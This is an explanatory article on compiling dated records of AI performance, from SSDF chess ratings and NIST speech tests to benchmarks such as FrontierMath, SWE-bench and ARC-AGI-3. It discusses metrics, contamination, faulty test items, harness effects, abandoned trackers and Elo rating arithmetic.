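# Tracking AI progress on specific tasks over time: games, perception and prediction

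## What a record of machine performance is, and who has kept them

A record of machine performance is a dated list of the scores that computer systems have reached on one task, such as playing chess, transcribing speech or deciding whether two photographs show the same person. Hobbyists began the longest such list in the 1980s, and at about the same time a US government laboratory began testing speech recognition to measure what research programmes were achieving. People who want to know how fast artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing have since used these lists, because few other sources measured machines in roughly the same way for decades. The tasks are narrow, and it is open to dispute how much a chess rating or a count of misheard words can reveal about AI as a whole, which depends in large part on how the keepers made the record.

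### The terms, with chess as the example

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF, from its Swedish name) played chess programs against one another and published a rating for each. The table below, based on those ratings, shows the top program at the end of seven of those years.

| End of year | Leading program | Rating | Highest year-end rating so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1631 | 1631 |
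| 1990 | Mephisto Portorose | 2138 | 2138 |
| 1991 | Mephisto Vancouver | 2127 | 2138 |
| 2000 | Fritz 6.0 | 2607 | 2607 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2935 | 2935 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3238 | 3238 |
| 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | 3586 |

The third column is a *performance series*, a set of dated scores for machines on one task, measured in a way meant to be comparable over time. The scores are not always fully comparable. In 2008 the SSDF moved some of its testing to a much faster computer just as Deep Rybka 3 appeared, so part of that year's 303-point jump came from the hardware.

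A *metric* is the rule that turns performance into a number. Here it is the Elo rating, which testers infer from game results so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the expected score between them. The shape of a progress curve, including whether it shows acceleration, depends on the metric. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a survey of how fast algorithms had improved, gives the example of a chess program whose speed keeps doubling. The number of positions it examines grows exponentially, while its Elo rating rises linearly.

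A *test set* is a fixed collection of items used to score systems. Most tasks need one, but chess ratings don't, because they are based on games against opponents. In 1998, for example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave every entrant in its speech recognition test the same three hours of news broadcasts to transcribe.

The *record frontier* is the line through the best score reached up to each date. The last column of the table approximates it. The line stays level when a year's leader scores below an earlier one, as happened in 1991. Later revisions can also change it. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023) rated Lc0 0.29.0, a program built on a neural network, at 3610 after 297 games, the first rating above 3600 in the list's history. By the end of the year, the program had played 600 games and its rating had dropped to 3586 (Sandin, 2023, *SSDF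 Rating List 2023-12-31*). A compiler who used only the May figure would have a record that the later list does not support. Second-hand tables can also introduce errors. At least one lists Lc0 0.26.3 as the leader at the end of 2022, at 3581, while Sandin (2022), in *THE SSDF RATING LIST 2022-12-31*, lists the newer version 0.28.2 first, at 3575.

The last element is the *human baseline*, the score of a stated group of people on the same task under stated conditions. Baselines often rest on less evidence than they appear to on a chart. The AI Index's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) dates the first method to surpass human performance on ImageNet, a large test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories, to 2015. According to a footnote, "human performance" was that of one person labelling images, who should not be treated as typical of anybody else. For SuperGLUE,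 a set of language tests, the baseline of just under 90 came from workers hired online to answer a sample of the questions. A horizontal line marked "human" can therefore show the score of one person, a group of online workers or the world champion.

### Why people compile them

Grace wrote her survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Its questions are still a fair summary of what forecasters want to learn from such data: how fast progress is, whether it is smooth or comes in jumps, whether it slows down or speeds up, and how much of it comes from large insights and how much from later tinkering.

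Grace asked because she was considering a scenario in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI. If algorithms reliably become twice as good every six months to five years, she reasoned, that process might run on roughly the same timescale. If they improve in big jumps, one lucky group could get far ahead of its rivals and stay there. She did not treat past rates as a direct forecast, since machines that matched human researchers might do the research faster and would probably attract far more money, but the histories were at least available. Across the six areas she found mostly gradual improvement. Chess programs gained about fifty Elo points a year over four decades, and Go programs gained about one stone a year over three decades (a stone is the unit of head start a stronger Go player gives a weaker one).

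The chess figure also shows how a forecast from such a series can go wrong. Adding fifty points a year to the 2007 rating of 2935 gives 3735 by the end of 2023. The leader's actual rating was 3586, about 150 points lower, even though the SSDF had moved to faster computers in the meantime.

The compiler's purpose also affects the numbers. Grace's evidence for this comes from programs that solve logical puzzles known as satisfiability problems. In regular competitions, where the organisers fixed the rules before anyone knew the results, solvers improved by 5 to 15 per cent a year. A researcher who wanted to illustrate the field's progress compiled a different set of problems, in which the time to solve one fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Both sets of figures may well be accurate, but the researcher chose the second set of problems afterwards because they showed fast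 progress. Grace therefore puts more trust in competitions and in problems that people singled out early. She thinks even these probably overstate progress somewhat, because what is easy to measure tends to improve faster than what is not.

### The compilers

The SSDF grew out of a group of subscribers to a Swedish computer chess magazine, *PLY*, in 1979. According to a post on a computer chess blog, *SSDF* (2012), the group became a formal association in 1984 to coordinate interest in computer chess in Sweden and publish the magazine, and it printed its first public rating list that year. Members ran the games at home on their own machines. The list is better evidence because the testers weren't trying to forecast AI and had no thesis about the rate of progress to illustrate. The last list, dated 31 December 2023, was based on 164,540 games.

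Chess has many other record-keepers. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Engine Rating Lists* includes at least five lists that enthusiasts founded between 2005 and 2014, one of which has since closed. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* (2026) dates the testing for another group of lists, CCRL, from 2005, and Banks (2026) announced a new edition in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*. However, a report cannot simply extend the Swedish series with CCRL's ratings. Stockfish 18 had a rating of 4103 in February 2026 on a CCRL list for a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions. The opponents, time limits and even the game are different, so the gap between that rating and the Swedish figure of 3586 is meaningless.

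Since 1987, NIST has supplied US government research programmes with common test sets and testing rules for speech recognition. *Measurements in Support of Research Accomplishments*, by Pallett, Garofolo and Fiscus, describes how this work began with word error rates and later widened to searching recordings and following news topics. The sponsors wanted research to advance, so when systems became good at one kind of speech, programme managers generally asked for something harder. This was sensible, but it interrupted the record of performance on any one kind of speech. For example, NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* began in 2002 with broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings in English, added other languages, covered only meetings from 2005, and held its last listed round in 2009. NIST also tests face recognition, and that programme continues.

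Around 2017 several people tried to gather the scattered results in one place. Sarah Constantin's essay *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) collected scores in games, images, speech and language to see whether deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, had lifted them above their earlier trends. She wrote it as a one-off piece rather than a running record. Eckersley and Nasser (2017) built a public notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research*, for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. They sorted results by problem, metric and measurement, and invited researchers to add new ones. Work on the notebook stopped after 2017, and the Foundation now keeps it online as an archive.

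Several of these compilations share sources, so a reader who finds the same steady climb in all of them is mostly seeing one record repeated. Eckersley and Nasser's notebook merged in the Swedish chess ratings, Grace's survey and Constantin's essay, along with other people's collections on vision and speech. Grace had herself plotted the Swedish ratings, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also cites them.

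AI Impacts, a research project that Grace co-founded, studies past technological trends for what they might imply about AI. It has published its own histories of particular tasks, but for current scores its page *AI performance trends*, last changed in February 2023, only directs readers to the archived notebook and to Papers with Code, a website that gathered benchmark results from research papers into public league tables. Meta, which owned Papers with Code, shut it down in 2025.

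Stanford University's AI Index, an annual report first issued in 2017, publishes scores for machine performance alongside many other statistics on the field. Its 2019 edition took ImageNet results from published papers and openly used them as a stand-in for broader progress in image recognition. The same edition shows how short a series can be when the test is too easy. GLUE, a set of nine language tasks, came out in May 2018, and by June 2019 the best systems had passed the score of non-expert humans. Its makers had already released SuperGLUE as a harder replacement, and within five months a Google model was about one point below the human baseline on that test. Researchers use the term *saturation* when the best systems score so near the maximum that a test no longer separates them. Sam Bowman, whose group made both tests, told the AI Index that the field was solving hard tasks about as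 fast as it could invent them, but had still not solved language understanding in any satisfying way.

The most active of the general compilations is *Trends in AI*, which the research institute Epoch AI was still updating in autumn 2026. Only one of its six headline figures measures what models can do. That figure is a capability index, which combines results on many tests into one score per model, and the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The other five describe chips, data centres and the computing power used in training. In 2013 Grace mostly collected outputs, because inputs such as researchers' time were harder to measure, but computing power can at least be estimated from outside, and it does not saturate.

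### The tasks and their keepers

Seven tasks recur in the rest of the discussion. They differ a good deal in how well anyone has looked after the record.

| Task | Usual metric | Keeper of the record | First year | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | SSDF; CCRL | 1984; 2005 | SSDF ended in 2023; CCRL active in September 2026 |
| Go | Handicap stones, or Elo rating | Ing Cup challenge matches; tournaments on the KGS Go Server | 1980s; 2005 | Ing Cup ended in 2000; Grace's KGS data stop in 2013 |
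| Scrabble | Share of games won | No standing keeper | None | Reports of separate matches |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate: wrong, missing and added words, divided by the words in a reference transcript | NIST | 1987 | Last Rich Transcription round in 2009; later scores scattered through papers |
| Face recognition | False non-match rate (same person wrongly rejected) at a fixed false match rate (different people wrongly accepted) | NIST | 2000 | Running |
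| Stock picking | Excess return: return above a stated benchmark, after allowing for risk | No standing keeper | None | Separate studies and fund results |
| Event forecasting | Brier score: mean squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 0 or 1 | Forecasting Research Institute | 2024 | Running, with new questions as old ones are settled |

The last row refers to ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a US non-profit, uses to score language models on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. It is by far the youngest of the standing records. For Scrabble and stock picking, a compiler has to build the series from single reports. Each report uses different opponents or a different period of market history, so the compiler should expect to have to justify every data point.

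Most of the older scores in the seven rows belong to systems built for a single task. Stockfish can only play chess, and a 1998 transcription system could not have told one face from another. The best chess, speech and face recognition scores from a past year therefore show what a well-funded team could get a machine to do on one task at a time, and no single machine achieved them all. Eckersley and Nasser included a metric for this in their notebook, "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system", and marked it as unsolved.

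More recently, developers have trained general models, mainly large language models, that attempt many tasks without being rebuilt for each. When the same model appears in a dozen series, its scores show how broad its abilities are, which scores from a dozen specialist programs cannot. This overlap also makes it possible to estimate an index such as Epoch AI's. But it makes the series less independent, because one strong new model can raise the best score in many of them in the same month. A record should therefore state which kind of system achieved each score. A new chess record from a specialist engine shows progress in chess engines, while the same rating from a general model would also be evidence of how far general training can replace specialist design.

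## Collecting the results: what to include and what to write down

The choice of which results to include in a performance series affects the slope of the curve. Someone who chooses after seeing the scores may favour, perhaps without noticing, the tests and years that fit a story. It is safer to decide on the task, the metric and the rule for including results before looking at the scores.

### Which tasks get into the record

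Some tasks become famous because progress on them was fast. Grace found this in several of her six areas. Software for mixed integer programming (finding the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers) had roughly doubled in speed each year, but people had drawn attention to it because of that improvement. Other optimisation problems in her survey improved less consistently. Her physics simulation examples came from people who had picked them to show what better software could achieve. Unusually slow progress can also make a task well known, but Grace advised treating many of these estimates of progress as optimistic.

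Grace illustrates the bias towards easily measured qualities with speech recognition. A system's errors in one fixed setting are simple to count, but it is much harder to measure the range of settings in which it works well, weighted by how often people would want to use it there. Developers can use the error count to guide their work, but the weighted range is closer to what most people want to know.

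Planning a comparison in advance prevents hand-picked results like the puzzle-solving times described earlier, but it doesn't make measurable tasks representative of other tasks. Grace still considers a sample of fast-moving tasks useful for showing how quick progress can be at the high end. It would be a mistake to treat the average of such a sample as typical.

The rule can be short. For example, a series on mathematics might include any general-purpose model, but only its results on the private problems, run by the test's maintainer with the same output limit for every model.

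### Whose scores to accept

Competitions are usually the cleanest source, because the organisers test everybody under the same rules. In 2007, the competition for puzzle solvers produced 78,507 timings on fixed hardware, but it took place only every year or two, and the organisers published the problems. Grace warned that some of the later improvement on repeated problems might come from developers tuning their programs to them.

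Between competitions, a compiler has to choose whether to use scores from independent evaluators or from developers. Epoch AI runs its own tests on FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, nearly all of them unpublished. OpenAI's published FrontierMath scores for its o3 models differ from Epoch's. The notes in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* list several possible reasons. OpenAI may have put better supporting software around the model or allowed more computing per answer, and it used 180 problems where Epoch used 290. The two sets of scores don't belong in one series, though none of these differences would be dishonest.

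Independence is also a matter of degree. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the hardest tier, along with their solutions. xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model, though Epoch kept editorial control. A record should note such ties even if nobody has shown that they changed a score.

Research papers also print scores for rival methods, and a compiler should be wary of copying those. Ritzert (2026), in *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, used a language model to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers on methods that learn from networks of linked items. In 67.1 per cent of the papers, at least one method had a significantly worse score than another paper had already recorded for it. Substituting the better score closed at least half the gap to the best known result in 38.5 per cent of cases.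 The first figure probably overstates the problem, because a paper with dozens of comparisons needs only one bad score to be counted, and the software may have merged results from different test procedures. Even so, weak scores for old methods make the newest one look like a bigger advance than it is.

### Which date, and which score

A result can have three dates: when the developer released the system, when somebody tested it and when a paper reported it. The test date works well for a competition, where the entrants are usually new, but it can mislead when evaluators retest systems that are already out. In November 2025, for example, Epoch gave models ten times as much text to work with on FrontierMath and retested a selection of recent ones. A chart by test date would show those models later than people could first use them. Using the release date avoids this problem, and the compiler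 can keep the test date in a separate column. A paper's date is a fallback, since papers can appear well after the system they describe.

A series also needs a rule for whether to record best or typical scores. Epoch ran GPT-5 Pro twice on the 48 hardest FrontierMath problems. The model solved six each time, or 13 per cent, but not the same six. Across both runs, it solved eight different problems, or 17 per cent. Both figures are valid, but a series that switches from single runs to the best of several will rise even if the models stay the same.

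Most leaderboards keep only the best results. *MetaLead* (Timmer, Bölücü and Wan, 2026) records every result reported in 43 machine learning papers. Earlier researchers had extracted 295 best results from these papers, while *MetaLead* contains 3,568 results, including 1,919 for existing methods used as comparisons and 840 for variations on the new methods. The best results are enough to draw a record frontier, but they don't show how far ordinary systems lagged behind it or how many attempts were made before each record was set. The number of attempts matters because, with enough of them, somebody will set a record partly by luck. It is therefore better to store every result and work out the frontier afterwards.

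### What a row should hold

The structure of Eckersley and Nasser's archived notebook is still worth copying. Its top level is the *problem*, an important category of task that a machine might learn. Each problem can have several *metrics*, usually with a test set attached. A *measurement* is one system's score on one metric at one time. The table below applies this structure to a single result from Epoch's tests, with more detail than the notebook required.

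| Level | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Task | Research-level mathematics |
| Metric | Rule for scoring | Share of problems with a correct final answer |
| Metric | Test set and version | FrontierMath Tier 4, version 1, 48 private problems |
| Measurement | System | Grok 4, a general language model from xAI |
| Measurement | Dates | Released July 2025; tested July 2025 |
| Measurement | Score | 2%, or one problem, in one run |
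| Measurement | Uncertainty | ±2 percentage points (standard error) |
| Measurement | Failed attempts | Connection errors on 8 problems, generally marked wrong |
| Measurement | Time or output limit | 128,000 tokens (fragments of words) per request |
| Measurement | Outside tools | Python |
| Measurement | Hardware | xAI's service; machines not stated |
| Measurement | Training data | Not stated |
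| Measurement | Tester and funding | Epoch AI; xAI paid for the test, OpenAI funded the problems |

The row on failed attempts considerably weakens the conclusion a reader would draw from the score alone, that Grok 4 could do almost none of this mathematics. If the model had solved all eight affected problems, it would have scored nine out of 48, or 19 per cent. That is unlikely, but the stated margin of two points is too small to include it.

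The margin covers only chance variation. For a share *p* of correct answers on *n* problems, the usual standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Epoch reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, scored 19 per cent on the 48 hardest problems, which gives a margin of about six points either way. On the 290 easier ones it scored 38 per cent, with a margin of about three points. A five-point lead on the smaller set may therefore be due to chance.

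The training data a system may use can be part of a metric's definition, as well as a detail to record with each result. Eckersley and Nasser wanted each metric to specify both the task to be learned and the kind of training data allowed. By 2017, systems had solved one reading test in their notebook with 10,000 training examples per task, but not with 1,000. Anyone recording these results without the number of examples would have had to list the test as both solved and unsolved.

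Hardware has distorted records, as when the Swedish chess testers changed computers. Outsiders often can't see the hardware when a model runs on its developer's servers, but the cost of the run or the number of tokens is a rough substitute. The starting position can also matter. For Atari video games, the notebook records whether play began after a random number of idle moves or from a moment in an expert's game.

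### Leaked answers and faulty questions

A complete row is of little use if the test itself is bad. The usual problems are faulty items and *contamination*, which occurs when a system's training data includes test items or their answers. A widely used programming test had both problems.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a fault and has to change the code so that it passes tests the model cannot see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company came to abandon the set, which it had published in 2024. The leading score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks, OpenAI had at least six software engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not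 consistently solved in 64 attempts.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of one particular solution, such as a function name that the description never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other faults. That makes about 82 bad tasks, or 16 per cent of the full 500. The 59.4 per cent can't be applied to the whole set, because OpenAI chose tasks on which a strong model struggled. But if those 82 were impossible without inside knowledge, the highest score a model could get honestly would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the leading score.

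Some models had been trained on information about the tasks used to test them. OpenAI began to suspect this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned an option introduced in a later version of the software. The tests required that option, but the task description did not. OpenAI then used another model to question systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the description. Such contamination raises scores while overly strict tests lower them, so a total can look reasonable even when both faults are present.

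OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. The leading pass rate on the set's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, but such a steep rise doesn't prove that the tasks are sound. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 per cent of them are broken. Its automated review, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 bad tasks and its panel of engineers found 249, so the error rate is uncertain. Some tests were lax enough to let incomplete fixes pass.

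Keeping problems private reduces the risk of leaks, but it doesn't prevent mistakes in them. In May 2026 a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Human review raised the figure to 42 per cent. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems on 12 June and removed 12, leaving 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models scored higher across the board on the new version, but their ranking stayed similar. Most earlier claims about which model was better therefore still held, but claims about how much of the test a model could do needed revising. A chart that joined the old scores to the new ones would show a jump in June 2026 that came partly from Epoch's corrections.

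The remedy is to run some older systems on the new version and measure how much their scores change. Eckersley and Nasser suggested much the same for the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest whose questions changed every year. They wanted the organisers to test the most successful past entrants on each year's questions.

Faulty runs can be easier to spot than faulty questions. On *Mizan* (2026), a test of language models in Iraqi Arabic, two models scored near zero on one part. One of them did worse than random guessing on that part but well on another, which pointed to a technical failure. The test's maintainers publicly withdrew both results, kept the old records and retested the models. A compiler should do the same, so that a reader who remembers the earlier figure can find out what happened to it.

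### Two scores for one model on the same day

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent on the same private games from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The scores differed mainly because of the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model can remember between moves.

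ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features the developer built for its own model. For Astra, these features preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings, but that explains little of the gap, because with the adapter Astra scored 98.6 per cent at the maximum setting and 96.7 per cent with reasoning switched off.

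OpenAI had complained in July about the official ARC-AGI-3 harness, which discarded a model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI argues that an evaluation should match the way people use its products. ARC Prize wants a comparison in which no developer gets special treatment, and thinks a truly general system should cope with the plain harness.

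A series about the relative progress of models should hold the harness constant, while one about the best performance anyone can get from a machine should allow the developer's own harness. Mixing the two is an error. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traces a widely repeated comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which the technology news site had itself published. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the matching figure for Astra is 62.7 per cent. That makes the improvement about 55 points rather than 92, which is still very large. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels, and a compiler can give each its own row.

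### When a tracker stops

If nobody updates a record, progress can seem to have stopped. When a line in Eckersley and Nasser's notebook ends in 2017, that may only be because nobody added later results. The notebook had gaps even while they were working on it. For one test of finding objects in photographs, its import log lists more than a dozen published scores as skipped. A "last checked" date for each series would let readers tell whether there were no new results or nobody had looked for them.

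Papers with Code, which opened in 2018, closed much more abruptly. CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code* (2026) dates the shutdown to 24–25 July 2025, says that Meta gave no notice, and counts 9,327 league tables on the site at the time. CodeSOTA runs a site meant to replace it, so it has an interest in making the loss look large. But *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) concludes that some of the information, including historical result tables, is not fully recoverable. In the forum thread *Missing dataset after PapersWithCode migration*, a user named Arnaud asked whether he should upload his missing datasets again, but nobody there could tell him what would happen to them.

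Much of the data survives. Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data, hosts the *paperswithcode Archive*. Its files date from the end of July 2025 and contain about 576,000 paper records, 300,000 links between papers and code, and 2,250 rows of evaluation tables. The last figure can't be compared directly with CodeSOTA's 9,327, because the two may count different units. The original data files also remain on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Coursera, an online course provider, dates their last update to 8 September 2025. Neither copy is being updated with new results.

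Papers with Code took results from anywhere, but Hugging Face's own league tables accept only models that are publicly available on its platform, so they are only a partial substitute. A record frontier built from them would leave out the closed commercial models that hold many of the records.

In May 2026 a Hugging Face employee relaunched PapersWithCode at a new address. Niels (2026), in *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features*, reported about 3,000 results after the first week and was gradually adding more. Anyone combining the archived and revived tables still has to fill the ten-month gap between them and check that both used the same version of each test.

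## Chess: ratings from games between programs

Testers measure chess programs by having them play each other, so there is no answer key that could leak or need correcting. But each program's score depends on its opponents. A program that takes 64 per cent of the points may be strong or may have faced weak opponents, and testers can judge those opponents only from their results against other programs. The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for human tournaments, estimates the strengths of all the programs together from these results.

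### From results to ratings

Suppose one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's. Counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the stronger player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

| Rating lead (*d*) | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

The 400 in the formula only sets the size of a rating point. The formula gives an expected score, but not the mix of wins, draws and losses that produces it. An expected 64 per cent could come from 64 wins and 36 losses in a hundred games, or from 28 wins and 72 draws.

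A rating list applies the formula to every pair of programs at once. In the simplest version, the software starts with trial ratings and uses them to predict each program's total score. It then raises the ratings of programs that did better than predicted, lowers those of programs that did worse, and repeats until the predictions match the results. A program's rating can therefore change because of games between other programs. If Reckless starts beating Berserk by more than expected, Stockfish's earlier wins over Reckless count for more.

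Only the differences between ratings have meaning. Adding 1,000 points to every program's rating would leave every prediction unchanged, so the list's keeper has to fix the scale by some convention. Pohl's *UHO-Top15 Engines Ratinglist* sets the program Stockfish 17.1 at 3854 and measures the other programs from there. Without a fixed point, the whole list can drift. In January 2026, the program Leela was rated 3830.6 on a list of fast games that Schröder was updating in *Diary STC rating list*. Its rating fell to 3827.0 after he added another program's games, and to 3823.8 some updates later, although Leela had played no new games. The first of these updates lowered Stockfish 17.1's rating by almost exactly the same amount, so Leela's lead over it stayed at about 43 points.

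### A worked example

Schröder began that month by testing a new development version of Stockfish, a free program that volunteers write together. It played 3,000 games against each of nine opponents, and over the 27,000 games it won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358. Its score was

*s* = (8,937 + ½ × 16,705) / 27,000 = 0.640

Turning the Elo formula round gives the rating lead that corresponds to a score:

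*d* = 400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)) = 400 × log₁₀(0.640 / 0.360) ≈ 100

The new version was therefore about 100 points stronger than its average opponent. To find the margin of error, one needs to know how much single results vary around the average. The variance per game is

(8,937 × 1² + 16,705 × (½)²) / 27,000 − 0.640² ≈ 0.0756

The square root of the variance, the standard deviation, is 0.275. Dividing it by the square root of 27,000 gives a standard error of 0.0017, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives a 95 per cent margin of about a third of a percentage point. Around a score of 64 per cent, each percentage point corresponds to about 7.5 rating points, so the margin on the rating lead is about 2.5 points either way.

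With 270 games instead of 27,000, the margin would be ten times as wide, at about 25 points, which is at least half a year's progress at the rates seen in chess. Draws narrow the margin because they keep results closer to the average. If the same 64 per cent score came only from wins and losses, the margin would be 4.3 points. Schröder's list shows a margin of 4.0 points for this version rather than about 2.5, presumably because the opponents' ratings are also uncertain.

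The average also covers opponents of different strengths. Stockfish scored 56.9 per cent against Reckless, the strongest of the nine on these results, and 71.0 per cent against Berserk, the weakest. Its fitted rating was 49.9 points higher than that of Reckless, which gives an expected score of 57.1 per cent. This is close to the actual score, but it is a weak test of the model because the same games helped to set the ratings.

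These margins of error don't account for faults in the set-up. Stormphrax 7.0 scored 41.4 per cent over 33,000 of Schröder's fast games, but lost every game at a normal tournament time limit. A rating from the tournament-speed games would have reflected the program's failure to handle the time limit, and another programmer hinted that the tester had not read the instructions. When a program's results differ that much between two settings, anyone compiling ratings should find out why before recording either result.

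### Fifty points a year

Grace's figure of fifty points a year also holds for the leader of the Swedish SSDF list from 1985 to 2007, and the rise was fairly smooth. The year-end ratings given earlier rose by 47 points a year both from 1990 to 2000 and from 2000 to 2007. L. Stephen Coles estimated in 1994 that the best programs had gained roughly forty points a year since 1960. At fifty points a year, each year's best program would score about 57 per cent against the previous year's best and about 95 per cent against the best from ten years before.

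The evidence that progress was this smooth is a little weaker than it looks. Grace and AI Impacts both took the year-end leaders from Wikipedia, and AI Impacts notes that it did not verify them. Jeff Sonas's 2003 chart, apparently based on the same Swedish data, is somewhat less smooth.

After 2008, ratings rose more slowly, by 23 points a year until the list ended in 2023. That is less than half the earlier rate, but it may not mean that progress in chess programming slowed as much, because draws may have changed what a point at the top of the list measures since 1995.

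CCRL and CEGT, which can extend the record, treat hardware differently from the SSDF. CCRL's volunteers own different computers, so they adjust the thinking time to match a reference machine, allowing less time per move on faster computers. Banks gives the current reference as an Intel i7-4770k, with Stockfish 10 as the program for measuring speed. This adjustment removes most of the effect of new hardware, whereas SSDF ratings rose as both machines and programs improved. CCRL has changed its standard at least once, since in 2013 it used an older processor and a longer time limit.

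CEGT's main list was still active in February 2026 and drew on almost 2.1 million games, according to Schüle (2026). Several of the group's other lists had stopped, some for lack of an administrator. The stopped lists included the one for faster games that Grace used in 2013, which was last updated in June 2025. CCRL was more active in September 2026, when it was running several lists and had just started testing Stockfish 19.

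The ratings of two recent Stockfish versions show how far apart the scales of the current lists are.

| List | Date | Version | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEGT, main list | February 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3612 |
| CCRL, Chess324 (a variant with shuffled pieces) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3829 |
| CCRL, FRC (a variant with more possible starting positions) | September 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 4093 |
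| Schröder, fast games | January 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3787 |
| Pohl, chosen openings | January 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 | 3854 (fixed) |

Stockfish 18 is rated 481 points higher on one list than on another. Anyone continuing the Swedish series with a new list would need programs rated on both lists, and would have to compare the gaps between those programs' ratings. If two programs were 100 points apart on one list and 60 on the other, adding a constant to one list's ratings would not be enough to match them to the other's, because a point would be a different size on each list.

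### The jump of 2008

The 303-point rise in the top Swedish rating in 2008 was about six times the usual yearly gain. AI Impacts counts it as a jump of four years ahead of the trend. Deep Rybka 3 and a new computer joined the list at the same time. The new computer had twice the processor speed of the old one, four times as many cores and a 64-bit operating system.

Separating these causes requires more than the leaders' Swedish ratings. The average program on the SSDF list gained 120 points with the change of computer, which leaves about 180 of the 303 points for the new program. Grace also compared CCRL and CEGT, which had not changed their hardware. Their top ratings jumped too when Rybka 3 appeared, but by roughly 120 points less than the Swedish one. Both comparisons suggest that the program improved greatly and that the new hardware added a smaller gain.

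The split is approximate, because the 120 points are an average and a program that made good use of four cores may have gained more. At the start of 2012, all the top programs on CEGT lost around 200 points at the same time, about as much as the leader had gained in 2008. Grace thought the 2008 rise reflected something real, rather than an error that CEGT removed in 2012, because separate lists had jumped at the same time. That seems the better reading, since an adjustment at CEGT could not have raised the ratings at CCRL.

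CCRL's record from 2006 to 2013 has two large jumps, in 2006 and 2008, and both came from new versions of Rybka. Twelve other changes in the leading program are much harder to see on the chart. The earlier steady gain of fifty points a year may have been the sum of many small advances, but in these few years the pace of progress depended largely on Rybka.

### Ratings that change when the programs do not

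CEGT's drop in 2012 was almost certainly a recalibration, a change in the method that moves every rating. Banks told Grace that the jumps in CCRL's list towards 2013 most likely came from experiments with the rating method. More recently, a CCRL tester restarted the Chess324 list from scratch. On a chart of top ratings, each of these changes would look like a sudden advance or collapse.

A smaller problem is that the top rating can fall even when the method stays the same. After 2008 the best rating on the Swedish list fell about as often as it rose, although the best available play could not have got worse, since the older programs still existed. A rating can fall simply because a program has played more games, as happened to Lc0 in 2023. *The latest CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (14th March)* lists Stockfish 18 at 4103 on CCRL's FRC list. By September 2026 Stockfish 18 had slipped to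 4093, and Reckless 0.9.0 led with 4101. The top rating had dropped by two points although no program had become worse, and the changes are within the margins of error.

It is better to take all the ratings from one edition of a list and plot each program at its release date. This puts every program on the same scale, which removes the drift between editions, and the best rating so far cannot fall. An old program's rating may still come from games on an old computer.

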